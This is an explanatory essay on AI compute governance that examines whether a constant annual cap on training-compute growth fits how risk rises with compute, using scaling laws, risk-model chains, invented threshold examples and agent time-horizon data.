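# Why equal multiples of training compute may not add equal risk

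## What a cap on compute growth limits, and what it assumes about risk

A cap on compute growth limits how much more computing power AI developers may use each year to train their largest models. It is one way of deliberately slowing AI, which Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) call "pacing the frontier" in *How to pace the US frontier*. They define this as moderating when AIs above a chosen capability level appear in a given jurisdiction. By the end of 2026, leaders of the large laboratories were also proposing ways to slow AI. In November, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called for common limits that companies would not cross until researchers can better understand and monitor AI behaviour, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*. Eight days later, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published principles for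 US legislation that include "speed limits", as UA.News reported in *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026).

These proposals would limit different things. Pachocki's limits would rest partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes shifting a company's computing power away from research that makes models more capable. It roughly estimates that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion" (AI systems rapidly improving AI) by a year. A growth cap limits the size of a single training run and raises that limit by a fixed multiple every year. The fixed multiple is convenient, but it assumes that doubling a small model adds about as much danger as doubling a very large one.

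### Training compute, multiples and orders of magnitude

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations a computer performs to train a model, which involves feeding it a very large amount of data and repeatedly adjusting its internal numbers, called parameters. The usual unit is the FLOP, short for floating-point operation. A single Nvidia A100 chip, which performs 312 trillion operations a second, performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP in a week (Heim and Koessler, 2024, *Training Compute Thresholds*). This total is easy to confuse with a chip's speed. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, compares the total to the distance a car has travelled.

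Real models have used far more compute than one chip provides in a week. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute, estimates that OpenAI used 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP to train GPT-3 (May 2020) and 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train GPT-4 (March 2023), though it labels the GPT-4 figure low-precision. Its estimate for xAI's Grok-3 (February 2025) is 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The largest training run in Epoch AI's summary is Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, but developers publish few figures and later models may well have used more.

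Training compute figures are so large that ratios are more useful than differences. The ratio of one model's training compute to an earlier model's is called a compute multiple. GPT-4 used about 68 times the compute of GPT-3, and Grok-3 about 22 times that of GPT-4. Researchers often express these ratios in orders of magnitude, or OOMs, where one OOM is a factor of ten. A doubling is 0.3 OOM, a factor of 3.2 is 0.5 OOM, and the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 was about 1.8 OOM. Successive steps are combined by multiplying their multiples or adding their OOMs, so two tenfold steps make a hundredfold step, or 2 OOM.

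Multiples are also the natural unit because each step up in capability takes multiplicatively more compute, as ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* explains. Part of the evidence for this comes from scaling laws, which are fitted formulas that relate a model's prediction error to its training compute, its size and the amount of data. This error, which researchers call loss or (for language models) log-perplexity, measures how badly the model predicts text it did not see in training, so lower is better. Loss falls fairly smoothly as compute grows, which is why developers can plan a very expensive run from much cheaper ones. But scaling laws cover only prediction error. Practical abilities, such as writing a working exploit for a software flaw, tend to improve as loss falls, but less predictably and with occasional surprising leaps, according to *The Role of Compute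 Thresholds for AI Governance*.

### How an annual cap works: 0.2 OOM a year

In a 2023 forum post, *The 0.2 OOMs/year target*, Cleo Nardo proposed such a cap, arguing that humanity should keep the growth of training compute below 0.2 orders of magnitude (OOM) a year between 2020 and 2050. At that limit, compute would grow by about 58% a year, doubling every 18 months and rising a hundredfold each decade.

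Nardo set the starting limit at 10²⁴ FLOP for 1 January 2022, so the base-10 logarithm of the largest permitted run in year Y is 24 + 0.2 × (Y − 2022). Nardo chose a past date because, if the limit started from whatever models existed on the day of the agreement, anyone who wanted a looser limit would gain by delaying the talks.

The model sizes above show how far this schedule departs from what happened.

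| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Released | Schedule reaches this size |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 3.1 × 10²³ | May 2020 | within the limit from the start |
| GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | March 2023 | mid-2028 |
| Grok-3 | 4.6 × 10²⁶ | February 2025 | spring 2035 |

Nardo used a higher estimate of GPT-4's compute, 2.8 × 10²⁵, and so got March 2029. With either estimate, the target amounts to a moratorium of several years on anything larger than GPT-4, as Nardo acknowledges.

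When Nardo wrote, training compute was growing by about 0.5 OOM a year. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) gives a growth rate of 5x a year for frontier language models since 2020 (90% interval 4x to 6x), which is 0.7 OOM a year, or a doubling every 5.2 months. At that pace, compute would grow about 3,000-fold in five years, compared with tenfold under the cap. The cap would spread one year of recent growth over three and a half years.

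The cap is close to one other trend, the growth in AI chips' performance per dollar, which Epoch AI puts at 49% a year since 2023, or 0.17 OOM. If that continues, a developer that trains at the limit every year would need to raise its real spending on the run by only about 6% a year, whereas training costs now grow 3.5x a year. The cap would therefore let developers put most of the gain from better chips into larger training runs, but it would stop nearly all growth from larger budgets. Critics worry that this would leave a compute overhang, meaning unused capacity to train much larger models quickly once someone lifts or evades the limit.

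What counts towards the limit matters as much as the rate. Nardo's suggested measure, the "effective training footprint", adds up all the operations since the model's first random state, including later fine-tuning. If a developer joins several models into one, it sums their footprints. It also adjusts for better methods, so if a major algorithmic advance halves the compute needed for a given score, the footprint of every model that uses the advance doubles. The measure is therefore a version of effective compute, which is training compute adjusted so that equal values mean roughly equal capability. Research that *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites finds that better algorithms contribute the equivalent of a doubling of compute every nine months, or about 0.4 OOM a year. If a cap of 0.2 OOM a year ignored algorithms, effective compute could still grow by about 0.6 OOM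 a year, three times the stated rate. If the cap counted them in full, better algorithms alone would use up the allowance, even with no increase in physical compute.

Nardo modelled the form of the proposal on climate policy. The 2°C target in the Paris agreement gave governments, companies and campaigners a shared, measurable goal, even where they disagreed about policies and motives. The 0.2 OOM target was meant to do the same for AI, so the post deliberately attaches no specific policy or justification to it. The closest it comes to justifying the pace is an economic argument that the economy needs five to ten years to adapt to a shock on the scale of ChatGPT, so faster growth would bring little benefit. A commenter on the post noticed a difference between the two targets that bears on risk. The 2°C target limits the level of warming, with no fixed allowance per decade, whereas a growth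 cap limits only the speed of growth and allows the same speed at every level of compute.

### Three kinds of threshold

A cap on compute growth is easily confused with the thresholds in existing laws and company policies. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) distinguishes three kinds of threshold by what each measures and is good for.

Compute thresholds are amounts of training compute above which extra duties apply. Under the EU's AI Act, regulators presume "systemic risk" in any general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and its developer must then evaluate it, report serious incidents and keep it secure. A 2023 US executive order, which President Trump has since revoked, set a reporting threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP. Because these thresholds are fixed while training compute grows, they cover more models each year. Epoch AI found that only one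 developer had passed 10²⁶ FLOP by February 2025, with Grok-3, and extrapolated that around 30 models would pass it by the start of 2027. Koessler and her co-authors see these thresholds as a first filter for models worth a closer look.

A developer must add safeguards before going further if its model reaches a capability threshold, which is a specified ability such as giving a novice usable instructions for a biological weapon. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have written such thresholds into their safety policies. Abilities are more directly linked to harm than compute is, and Koessler and colleagues would make capability thresholds the main trigger for safeguards, including a pause.

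Risk thresholds limit the harm itself. Risk here combines probability and severity, most simply by multiplying them. If a model raises the yearly chance of an attack that would kill a million people by 0.01 percentage points, it adds 100 expected deaths a year. Other industries use such limits. American aviation rules limit the probability of a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing to one in a billion per flight-hour, and British nuclear regulators treat a yearly risk of death to a member of the public above one in 10,000 as unacceptable. Regulators would ideally use risk thresholds for AI too, but nobody can yet estimate AI risk reliably enough. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend that companies use them mainly to help set capability thresholds.

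A growth cap measures compute, as a compute threshold does, but its effect is much more severe because it forbids any run that exceeds it. Koessler and colleagues argue against using compute to decide whether a risky activity may go ahead, because it is too crude a proxy. Heim and Koessler suggest matching cruder measures with less burdensome and less final requirements. However, a developer knows a run's compute before training begins, whereas testers can examine abilities only once there is a model to test. Anyone who wants to act before a dangerous model exists therefore has to rely on something like compute. Still, if compute is to determine what developers may build, the growth allowed should bear some relation to the harm that a larger run would add.

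### The equal-increment assumption

Let x be the order of magnitude (OOM) of training compute, so that x = 25 means 10²⁵ FLOP, and let R(x) be the expected harm from models of that size. A cap of 0.2 OOM per year lets the largest models move from x to x + 0.2 in a year, which adds expected harm of R(x + 0.2) − R(x). A regulator who wants each year to add about the same risk can use a constant allowance only if this difference is about the same at every x, meaning that risk rises in a straight line when plotted against compute on a logarithmic scale. Nardo's post leaves out justifications and doesn't claim that risk rises this way, but a constant allowance treats equal multiples of compute as if they added equal risk.

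The assumption joins two claims, that equal multiples of compute bring equal gains in ability and that equal gains in ability bring equal gains in risk. Both are shaky. On ability, Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* notes that Grok 4 was pretrained on more data than any earlier model, yet assessments did not find it markedly better than smaller rivals such as GPT-5. On risk, Heim and Koessler note that harm also depends on factors besides ability, such as how many malicious actors there are, whether AI helps attackers more than defenders, and how well institutions cope. If defences improve as models grow, a constant allowance could be tolerable even if each equal multiple of compute would otherwise add more risk than the last.

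A regulator might still reasonably adopt the constant allowance because it is simple, checkable and harder to game than a test score. One rate and one starting date fix the limit for decades ahead, so a company can plan around it. Developers already estimate a run's compute carefully beforehand because runs are so expensive, and Heim and Koessler note that the companies supplying the computing power can verify usage without seeing the model's design or data. A developer can tune a model to do badly on a particular benchmark and lose little, but using less training compute with the same methods makes the model weaker.

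Each of these holds less firmly for an allowance this small. Checking depends on access to hardware records. When Epoch AI instead inferred compute from benchmark scores and compared the results with known values, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, which is more growth than the cap would permit in a year. The cap is easier to game if it counts only the main training run, known as pre-training. Heim and Koessler prefer to count only that run, for practical reasons, but acknowledge that later improvements can be worth as much as 5 to 20 times the training compute. Under a 0.2 OOM cap, that equals between three and a half and six and a half years of permitted growth.

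The assumption that equal multiples of compute add equal risk is most doubtful in three domains. The revoked US order named two of them, which are helping non-experts obtain biological or chemical weapons and carrying out powerful offensive cyber operations. In biology, a model that explains what textbooks explain adds little danger, and much of the harm may come only when a model can replace an expert who knows why an experiment failed. In cyber offence, a model that completes nine steps of a ten-step intrusion still needs a skilled person for the last one, so the tenth step may matter more than the first nine. The third domain is AI research. The Straits Times reported Pachocki's warning that AI could speed up its own development as soon as 2027, faster than researchers learn to monitor it. In this domain, another multiple of compute could also speed up every later advance, including the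 algorithmic advances that a cap on raw compute does not limit.

If risk rises slowly for a long time and then steeply, a constant cap on compute growth is too strict in the early years, too loose in the later ones, or both. Whoever sets the cap must then decide whether to tighten it as models approach a dangerous-capability threshold, a level of ability at which a model could cause or enable severe harm unless developers add safeguards. Tightening it is workable only if someone can tell how close that threshold is before the next training run starts.

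## Calculating how much risk one more multiple of compute adds

The risk increment is the extra expected harm that comes with one more compute multiple. With R(x) again standing for expected harm, now counted per year, a multiple of m OOMs adds:

risk increment = R(x + m) − R(x)

Nobody has observed R for models larger than today's, so an analyst has to estimate its parts separately and combine them.

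### The chain from compute to harm

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), which came out of a workshop, calls for models that link a hazard (an ability latent in an AI model) to the harm that eventually results, with a probability on each step between them. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, multiply three terms: how often someone sets a harmful sequence of events in motion, the probability that the whole sequence then occurs, and the size of the harm. For deliberate misuse they split the first term into the number of people or groups who try and the number of attempts each makes in a year. With a separate term for safeguards, the formula becomes:

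R = people × attempts per person × chance of success × harm per success × share of attempts that safeguards miss

*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) cites a shorter version, which multiplies the probabilities that a capability exists, that someone misuses it and that harm follows.

Every term can change with compute, and because the terms multiply, modest changes in each can add up to a large change in risk. Suppose one more multiple of compute brings in 50% more people, raises attempts per person by 25%, doubles the chance of success and raises the harm per success by 20%. Risk then rises 4.5-fold, although no term more than doubles.

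Compute affects these terms through the model's prediction error. Error falls smoothly as compute grows, but each further multiple reduces it by less, as Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) acknowledge at the start of *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. If harm rose in proportion to the drop in error, equal multiples of compute would add less and less risk.

The curve can bend sharply upwards at the next link, where lower error becomes success at a whole task. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) divide a cyberattack into necessary steps and multiply the chances of getting through each one, given success at the one before. In an invented attack with ten steps, if nine succeed 95% of the time and one succeeds only 1% of the time, the whole attack succeeds 0.6% of the time. Perfecting the nine good steps would raise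 that only to 1%, but raising the weak step to 50% would raise it to 32%. Models can therefore improve at most steps of an attack for years while adding very little risk, until they improve at the weak step. The bend is less sharp when there is more than one way through a step. If attackers can try either of two independent methods, each with a 30% chance, they get through 51% of the time.

The estimates in the cyber paper fit this picture, since the estimators often identified a narrow bottleneck beyond which a model would have much greater offensive ability. But most of those estimators were language models prompted to play security experts, and Murray and colleagues call their results illustrative.

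Equal multiples of compute can also add unequal risk by changing how many people are able to cause harm. *Who Should We Fear More* (Sandberg and Nelson, 2020) models a biological attack as a chain of steps. It assumes that a few actors have great resources and skill while very many have little, and that an actor's chance of completing each step rises with their power along an S-shaped curve. In this model, an attack most likely comes from a powerful actor, even though weak ones are far more numerous. As the number of necessary steps falls, however, weak actors quickly become the more likely source. An AI model that did some of the steps for its user would have much the same effect. For illustration, suppose that 100 people can carry out some attack unaided, that this number quadruples whenever the required skill halves, and that each tenfold increase in compute halves the required skill.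 After three tenfold increases, 6,400 people could do it. Most of them would never want to, so lack of intent eventually limits the growth in risk.

Severity usually changes more slowly, unless better tools let attackers reach larger or better-defended targets. Safeguards change the shape of the risk curve only if their effectiveness changes with compute. A filter that always stops 90% of attempts cuts every risk increment by 90%, so the curve keeps its shape. If a more capable model helps attackers get around the filter, so that it stops only half of attempts, the share that gets through rises fivefold, from 10% to 50%, on top of any change in the other terms.

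To quantify these links, Murray and colleagues give specialists about five test tasks of increasing difficulty. For each task, the specialists estimate how likely an attacker would be to get through a given step with access to an AI model that could reliably solve that task but nothing harder. Interpolating between the answers gives a curve for each term. When nine cybersecurity specialists did this for one ransomware scenario, they disagreed much more about numbers of attackers and amounts of damage than about probabilities, and their disagreement about the first two widened as the tasks got harder. The estimates are therefore weakest for the more capable models, where a regulator would most want to know how steep the curves are.

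### An invented example with one threshold

The following numbers are invented. Let x be the number of OOMs above today's largest training run, and let the chance that an attempt at some dangerous task succeeds be:

P(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(x − 2) / 0.25))

This is a logistic curve, which starts near zero, climbs and levels off near one. The 2 puts the halfway point at 2 OOMs, or 100 times today's compute. The 0.25 sets the width of the climb, and a smaller number would make it steeper. At today's compute, the chance of success is 0.03%.

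| Step in OOMs above today | Compute at the end, relative to today | Chance of success at the end | Added by this step (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.5 | 3.2x | 0.25% | 0.2 |
| 0.5 to 1 | 10x | 1.8% | 1.6 |
| 1 to 1.5 | 32x | 12% | 10 |
| 1.5 to 2 | 100x | 50% | 38 |
| 2 to 2.5 | 316x | 88% | 38 |
| 2.5 to 3 | 1,000x | 98% | 10 |

Compute grows by a factor of 3.2 in each row, but the steps just before and after the halfway point each add nearly 180 times as much risk as the first step. If compute growth were capped at 0.2 OOM a year, the first five years would add less than 2 percentage points of risk and the next five would add 48.

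Now suppose that the number of attempts rises along with the chance of success, starting at 10 a year today and doubling with every OOM. Expected successes then rise by 0.03, 0.3, 3, 17, 30 and 29 a year over the six steps, and a seventh step would add 34. The seventh step adds more than the sixth even though the chance of success has almost stopped rising, because there are more attempts and nearly all of them succeed.

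### Why long tasks sharpen the curve

An unfinished weapon or a half-completed intrusion often does little harm, so the harm depends largely on whether the whole task succeeds. Some researchers argue that apparent jumps in AI ability come from all-or-nothing scoring, and that a finer measure would show steady progress. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* responds that all-or-nothing scoring is often the meaningful kind, as with self-driving cars, where the crash rate is what matters.

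If a model gets each step right with probability p, and a single mistake ruins the task, it completes t steps with probability p^t. Over 32 steps, small differences in p produce large differences in the chance of success.

| Reliability per step | Success over 32 independent steps | Success if failures become rarer as the task goes on |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.08% | 17% |
| 90% | 3.4% | 43% |
| 95% | 19% | 66% |
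| 99% | 72% | 92% |

(The last column depends on a revision to the simple formula, explained below.) Sinha and colleagues rearrange the formula to find the number of steps a model can complete half the time, which is ln(0.5)/ln(p), where p is its reliability on each step. This gives 3 steps at 80% reliability, about 7 at 90% and 69 at 99%. For the number to keep doubling from 1 step to 32, reliability has to rise from 50% to 71%, 84%, 92%, 96% and 98%. Each gain is smaller than the one before, so task length can double steadily even with diminishing returns on per-step reliability.

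Suppose each fixed multiple of compute halves the error per step, from 20% to 10%, 5%, 2.5%, 1.25% and 0.6%. On a one-step task, the successive gains in the chance of success shrink from 10 percentage points to 5, 2.5 and so on. On the 32-step task, they are 3, 16, 25, 22 and 15 points, so the curve stays low, climbs and then levels off instead of flattening from the start. Making the task even longer would mostly delay the climb. With 64 steps, it comes about one halving later, and the largest gain from one halving is still about 25 points. The steepness of the climb against compute therefore depends mainly on how quickly compute reduces the error.

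Real models can do worse or better than this formula predicts. Sinha and colleagues gave models a dictionary of words and numbers, told them which words to look up at each turn, and asked them to keep a running total. Nearly all the models did the first turn almost perfectly, but even the best of one group of open models fell below 50% within 15 turns. This was partly because models made more mistakes once their context contained earlier ones, which makes long tasks harder than p^t implies. Models that reason at length before answering did not show this effect, and GPT-5 in its reasoning mode carried out more than 2,100 steps. Models can also notice and correct errors, in which case p^t underestimates how often they succeed.

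In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) found that a constant failure rate per minute of human working time fitted the performance of AI agents on software and research tasks fairly well. On that view, doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. He changed his mind in February 2026 in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepting an analysis by Gus Hamilton in which the failure rate falls as the task proceeds. The fitted curves have a shape parameter of about 0.6, where 1 would mean a constant rate. In the example above, a shape of 0.6 makes 32 steps about as hard as eight independent ones, because 32^0.6 is 8. The last column of the table shows the result: success at 80% reliability is already 17%, and the climb is far less abrupt.

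That revision may also be mistaken. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that a curve of this kind cannot be used to tell whether failures become rarer as a task goes on, because the data mix easy and hard tasks. The long tasks that a model still completes tend to be easy for their length, so the average failure rate appears to fall even if it is constant or rising in each task. Zhao found no evidence of falling failure rates in repeated runs of the same task. For some of the most capable models, the evidence pointed to rising rates, though this rests on assumptions that cannot be checked with the data. It is therefore unclear which column is closer to the truth. The 32-step success rates in the two columns differ most when reliability is low, which is when a regulator would be looking for early signs.

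### What measured time horizons imply about steepness

The gap between early and late increments depends heavily on the width of the climb. In the invented example, the largest step adds nearly 180 times as much risk as the first, but it would add 8 times as much if the width were 0.5 OOM instead of 0.25.

Published data give a rough idea of the width, at least for software tasks. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, reports each model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a person needs, that the model completes half the time. According to its *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the horizon at 80% success is four to six times shorter. METR's fitted curve for a task of length t and a model with horizon h is:

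chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here β measures how quickly success falls with task length. According to Zhao, the 80% horizon divided by the 50% horizon equals 4^(−1/β). β is therefore 1 if the 50% horizon is four times the 80% horizon, and about 0.77 if it is six times.

For a task of fixed length, this formula becomes the logistic curve of the invented example if every tenfold increase in compute multiplies the horizon by a constant a. The width is then 1/(β × ln a). In data up to early 2025, horizons doubled about every seven months, while the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year. If the growth in compute caused all of this lengthening, a tenfold increase would multiply the horizon by about 5.5, and the width would be between 0.6 and 0.8 OOM. Over the 2 OOMs before the threshold, the largest half-OOM step would then add only three to five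 times as much as the first. If horizons doubled every four months with the same growth in compute, the width would be 0.34 to 0.43 OOM, and the largest step would add 13 to 36 times as much as the first. For the width to be 0.25 OOM, as in the invented example, each tenfold increase would have to multiply the horizon by at least 55.

So the invented example is steeper than these figures support for an average software task. The true curve for compute alone is probably less steep than the estimates above, because better algorithms and tools also lengthened the horizons.

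For a single task, the chance of success may rise more steeply than the average curve suggests. Some tasks are easy for a model while others of the same length are nearly impossible, and averaging several steep curves that rise at different points produces one gentle curve. Repeated runs support this explanation. Zhao cites another team's analysis, which found that 83% of METR's sets of repeated runs were all successes or all failures, compared with about 60% if the runs were independent. In Zhao's own estimates for the most capable models, the typical steepness for an individual task was about 1.9 or 2.6, depending on the release of METR's data, compared with roughly 1 for the average curve. Those estimates weakened for the newer release when he kept only tasks that METR had timed with real people. If they hold, the risk curve for one particular attack is about twice as steep as the curve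 for a broad mixture of attacks.

### If nobody knows where the threshold is

The calculations so far assume that the analyst knows at what amount of compute the risk starts to climb. Heim and Koessler stress that the risk at different amounts of compute is very uncertain, and a defender of a constant allowance can use that uncertainty to make a serious argument.

Suppose one dangerous-capability threshold lies somewhere between today's training compute and about a thousand times as much, which is ten doublings. Suppose also that we have no reason to think the threshold is more likely to fall in one doubling than in another. Each doubling then has a one in ten chance of crossing it. If crossing it causes harm H, every doubling adds the same expected harm, H/10.

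The argument does not need a sudden jump, and it works for a climb of any steepness. For a given threshold, the risk that a step of m OOMs adds is the gap between the S-curve and a copy of it shifted sideways by m. To average over all the places where the threshold might be, add up that gap along the whole curve, which gives the area between the two copies. At every height they are exactly m apart, so the area is m, however steep or gentle the curve. If the threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere in a range W OOMs wide, then, leaving aside the two ends of the range:

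expected risk increment = H × m / W

In the invented example, the increments add up to 100 percentage points. If the halfway point were equally likely to fall at any of ten positions half an OOM apart, every step well inside the range would have an expected increment of 10 points. A steeper curve concentrates the 100 points in fewer steps, but any given step is proportionally less likely to be one of them, so its expected increment is still 10 points. On this argument, the curve's steepness gives no reason to tighten at any particular level of compute. A regulator who guesses where to tighten will probably guess wrong, and will slow useful development without avoiding much harm.

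The calculation leaves out what regulators learn as compute grows. After one doubling without a crossing, only nine equally likely doublings remain, so the chance that the next one crosses is 1/9. The chance then rises to 1/8, 1/7 and so on, reaching 1 when only one doubling is left. This is consistent with each doubling having a 1/10 chance when seen from the start. For example, the chance that the third doubling is the dangerous one is 8/10 (the chance of getting that far) times 1/8, which is 1/10. Equal increments are therefore correct for someone who must commit to the whole schedule today, but someone who decides each year whether to allow the next run faces a rising risk from that run. Ten doublings would take 15 years under a cap of 0.2 OOM a year, which leaves many chances to decide again.

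This reply depends on the range having an end. If the chance of a crossing were 1/10 at every doubling and there were no last doubling, a long safe period would not change the risk of the next doubling. A safe period could even be reassuring if nobody knew the chance per doubling. Suppose every value from 0 to 1 seems equally likely at first. By Laplace's rule of succession, the chance that the next doubling crosses after n safe ones is then 1/(n + 2), which falls from 1/2 at the start to 1/10 after eight safe doublings.

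Which version applies depends on whether there is reason to think the threshold cannot be far off. For many dangerous capabilities there is, because people define the threshold by what human experts can do, and testers can see models moving towards it. A regulator has a weak case for tightening if all they know is that nothing has gone wrong so far. The case is much stronger if tests show a model completing most of a dangerous task, because that rules out the distant part of the range. This reasoning also assumes that someone would notice a model crossing the threshold, which is doubtful when tests draw out less than the model can do.

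### When increments are equal, rising or falling

Risk increments rise where the graph of R against the logarithm of compute curves upwards, and they fall where it curves downwards.

| Situation | Risk added by successive equal multiples |
|---|---|
| Risk grows in proportion to the logarithm of compute | Equal |
| Threshold equally likely anywhere over a range of log compute, schedule fixed once | Equal |
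| Many similar thresholds, evenly spaced | Roughly equal |
| One threshold ahead, at a roughly known distance | Rising |
| Risk multiplies by the same factor with every multiple | Rising |
| Success already near certain, but more people keep trying | Rising |
| One threshold already passed, other terms constant | Falling |
| Defence improves faster than attackers do | Falling, and possibly below zero |

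When risk grows by a constant proportion with each multiple of compute, each multiple adds more risk than the last. If risk starts at 1 unit and doubles with every multiple, successive multiples add 1, 2, 4 and 8 units. If risk is proportional to compute, each tenfold increase adds ten times as much risk as the one before. Either pattern would undermine a constant allowance per multiple, even if risk never jumped at a threshold.

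Equal multiples of compute can again add roughly equal risk if there are several thresholds in a row. Suppose a new threshold comes every OOM, each as wide as the one in the invented example and each adding the same harm when a model passes it. As the risk from one threshold levels off, the risk from the next starts to rise, so every half-OOM step adds about half of one threshold's harm. A constant allowance would then suit a regulator concerned with a long series of dangers of similar size. It would work badly if later thresholds added more harm than earlier ones, for example if the series ran from small frauds to attacks on power grids.

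After a single threshold, the increments shrink in the same way they grew, falling to 10, 1.6 and 0.2 percentage points in the invented example. Even though the increments are small at that stage, the chance of success stays close to 100%, so the yearly harm is at its highest, and slowing further growth in compute would do little to reduce it.

Whether defence can reverse the pattern depends on how fast it improves relative to attack. Once success is almost certain and attempts double with every OOM, defenders have to halve the share of attempts that get through per OOM to keep harm constant. If they cut it to a third, harm falls by a third per OOM and the risk increments are negative. Some of these gains come from the models themselves, which defenders can use to find and repair software flaws. Others take time, because people have to install the repairs, train staff and change procedures.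 *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* suggests that responsible work on the most advanced models could let society develop defences before dangerous abilities spread more widely. To the extent that defence takes time, the harm added by one more multiple of compute depends on how many years the increase is spread over, as well as on where it falls on the curve.

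## Checking how closely dangerous abilities follow compute

Training compute affects a model's potential for harm through its prediction error, which researchers can link to compute with a formula. If dangerous abilities followed prediction error just as closely, a regulator could estimate the danger of a training run before it began. The evidence that they do is much weaker than the evidence linking error to compute.

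### What a fixed multiple does to prediction error

A common form of scaling law is:

loss = floor + A × C^(−a)

C is training compute, and A and a are constants that researchers fit to a series of training runs. The floor is the error that would remain no matter how much compute a developer used, because text is partly unpredictable. For example, even a perfect model could not always predict what name a programmer will give a new variable. The rest of the error is called the reducible loss.

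When compute grows by a factor of k, the reducible loss is multiplied by k^(−a). With a = 0.1, tenfold compute removes 21% of the reducible loss, whatever the size of the earlier run. A doubling removes about 7%, and a year's growth under a cap of 0.2 OOM removes about 4.5%. Halving the reducible loss takes about a thousand times the compute, or 15 years of growth at that cap. These results are sensitive to the exponent. Tenfold compute removes only 11% of the reducible loss if a is 0.05, but 29% if it is 0.15.

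In this invented example, the loss today is 1.0, the floor is 0.5 and a is 0.1.

| Compute relative to today | Loss | Fall from the row above | Share of reducible loss removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1x | 1.000 | | |
| 10x | 0.897 | 0.103 | 21% |
| 100x | 0.815 | 0.082 | 21% |
| 1,000x | 0.751 | 0.065 | 21% |
| 10,000x | 0.699 | 0.052 | 21% |

Each equal multiple of training compute removes the same share of the remaining reducible loss, so raw loss falls by less each time. The formula doesn't show which of these measures, if either, matters for danger. Its constants also change with better data or model design, so a curve fitted to last year's training recipe may not describe this year's models.

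### The dispute over sudden abilities

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) started a long argument. It called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that it can't be predicted by extrapolating the smaller models' scores. On several tests, models did no better than guessing over a wide range of sizes and then improved abruptly. If dangerous abilities appear this way, increasing compute by the same multiple could be harmless many times in a row and then harmful, without tests of smaller models showing it in advance.

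*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) summarizes a 2023 reply by Schaeffer and colleagues, who attributed the jumps to nonlinear or discontinuous metrics rather than to a fundamental change in larger models. For example, suppose that on a multiple-choice question, the probability a model gives to the right answer rises from 10% to 20%, 30% and 40% across four model sizes, while the likeliest wrong answer stays at 35%. If each model picks its likeliest answer, the first three are wrong and the fourth is right. Accuracy on that question jumps from 0% to 100%, even though the probability of the right answer rose steadily.

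As the last section explained, all-or-nothing scoring suits harms that need a whole task done, so the jump remains dangerous. Schaeffer's argument may still give regulators a way to see the jump coming. If testers record a model's chance of success at each step of a dangerous task, those chances may rise well before the success rate for the whole task does.

Later work suggests that the metric is only part of the explanation. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* compared models by their loss, because the same training compute can produce different losses depending on how it is split between model size and data. For example, Meta's LLaMA-13B outperformed the much larger GPT-3 on a broad test of knowledge despite using less compute. Models with the same loss scored similarly, whatever their size. But some abilities stayed at chance level until the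 loss fell below a critical value, even under smooth metrics. Loss was therefore a better guide than compute, but a regulator would still have needed to know the critical value for each ability, and the study could find those values only by examining models on both sides of them.

Some jumps may instead reflect changes in what developers trained on. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, examined the growing practice of using knowledge about evaluation tasks during training. This practice isn't cheating, as training on the test questions would be, but it makes newer models look better on a test for reasons unrelated to their size. When they trained all the compared models on the same task-relevant data before testing them, the apparent emergence gradually disappeared. This could reassure a regulator about jumps on public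 benchmarks, but less so about misuse, because an attacker who can train a smaller model further on a dangerous task may bring out an ability that ordinary tests of that model miss.

Even so, the loss curve can't be used to predict when a model will gain a particular ability. A commenter in the forum discussion *Are emergent abilities of large language models a mirage* suggests that the curve is smooth because it averages hundreds or thousands of separate S-shaped improvements. The arithmetic supports this. Suppose one in every million pieces of test text depends on a certain skill, and a new model raises its probability of predicting those pieces from 1% to 90%. Its average loss falls by only about 0.0000045, which is too little to notice. The commenter complains that people extend a straight line of loss on a graph but cannot say at what loss a model will be able to do any given thing.

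### OpenAI's loss figures

In November 2026, OpenAI published the loss of each of its main models since GPT-3.5 in a post by Pachocki, who argues that this one number largely describes the range of abilities its models have had. The losses are log-perplexities on a set of the company's own code. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, each loss converts into the average probability (strictly, the geometric mean) that the model gives to the correct next token, the small piece of text it predicts at each step.

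| Log-perplexity | Average probability of the correct token | What Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|
| About 0.99 | 37% | GPT-3.5: fluent conversation |
| About 0.91 | 40% | GPT-4: productive use of written-out reasoning |
| Below 0.8 | Above 45% | "Transformative" ability in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| About 0.76 | 47% | Groundbreaking results on open mathematics problems |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | 50% to 51% | Further transformative abilities, which he cannot specify |

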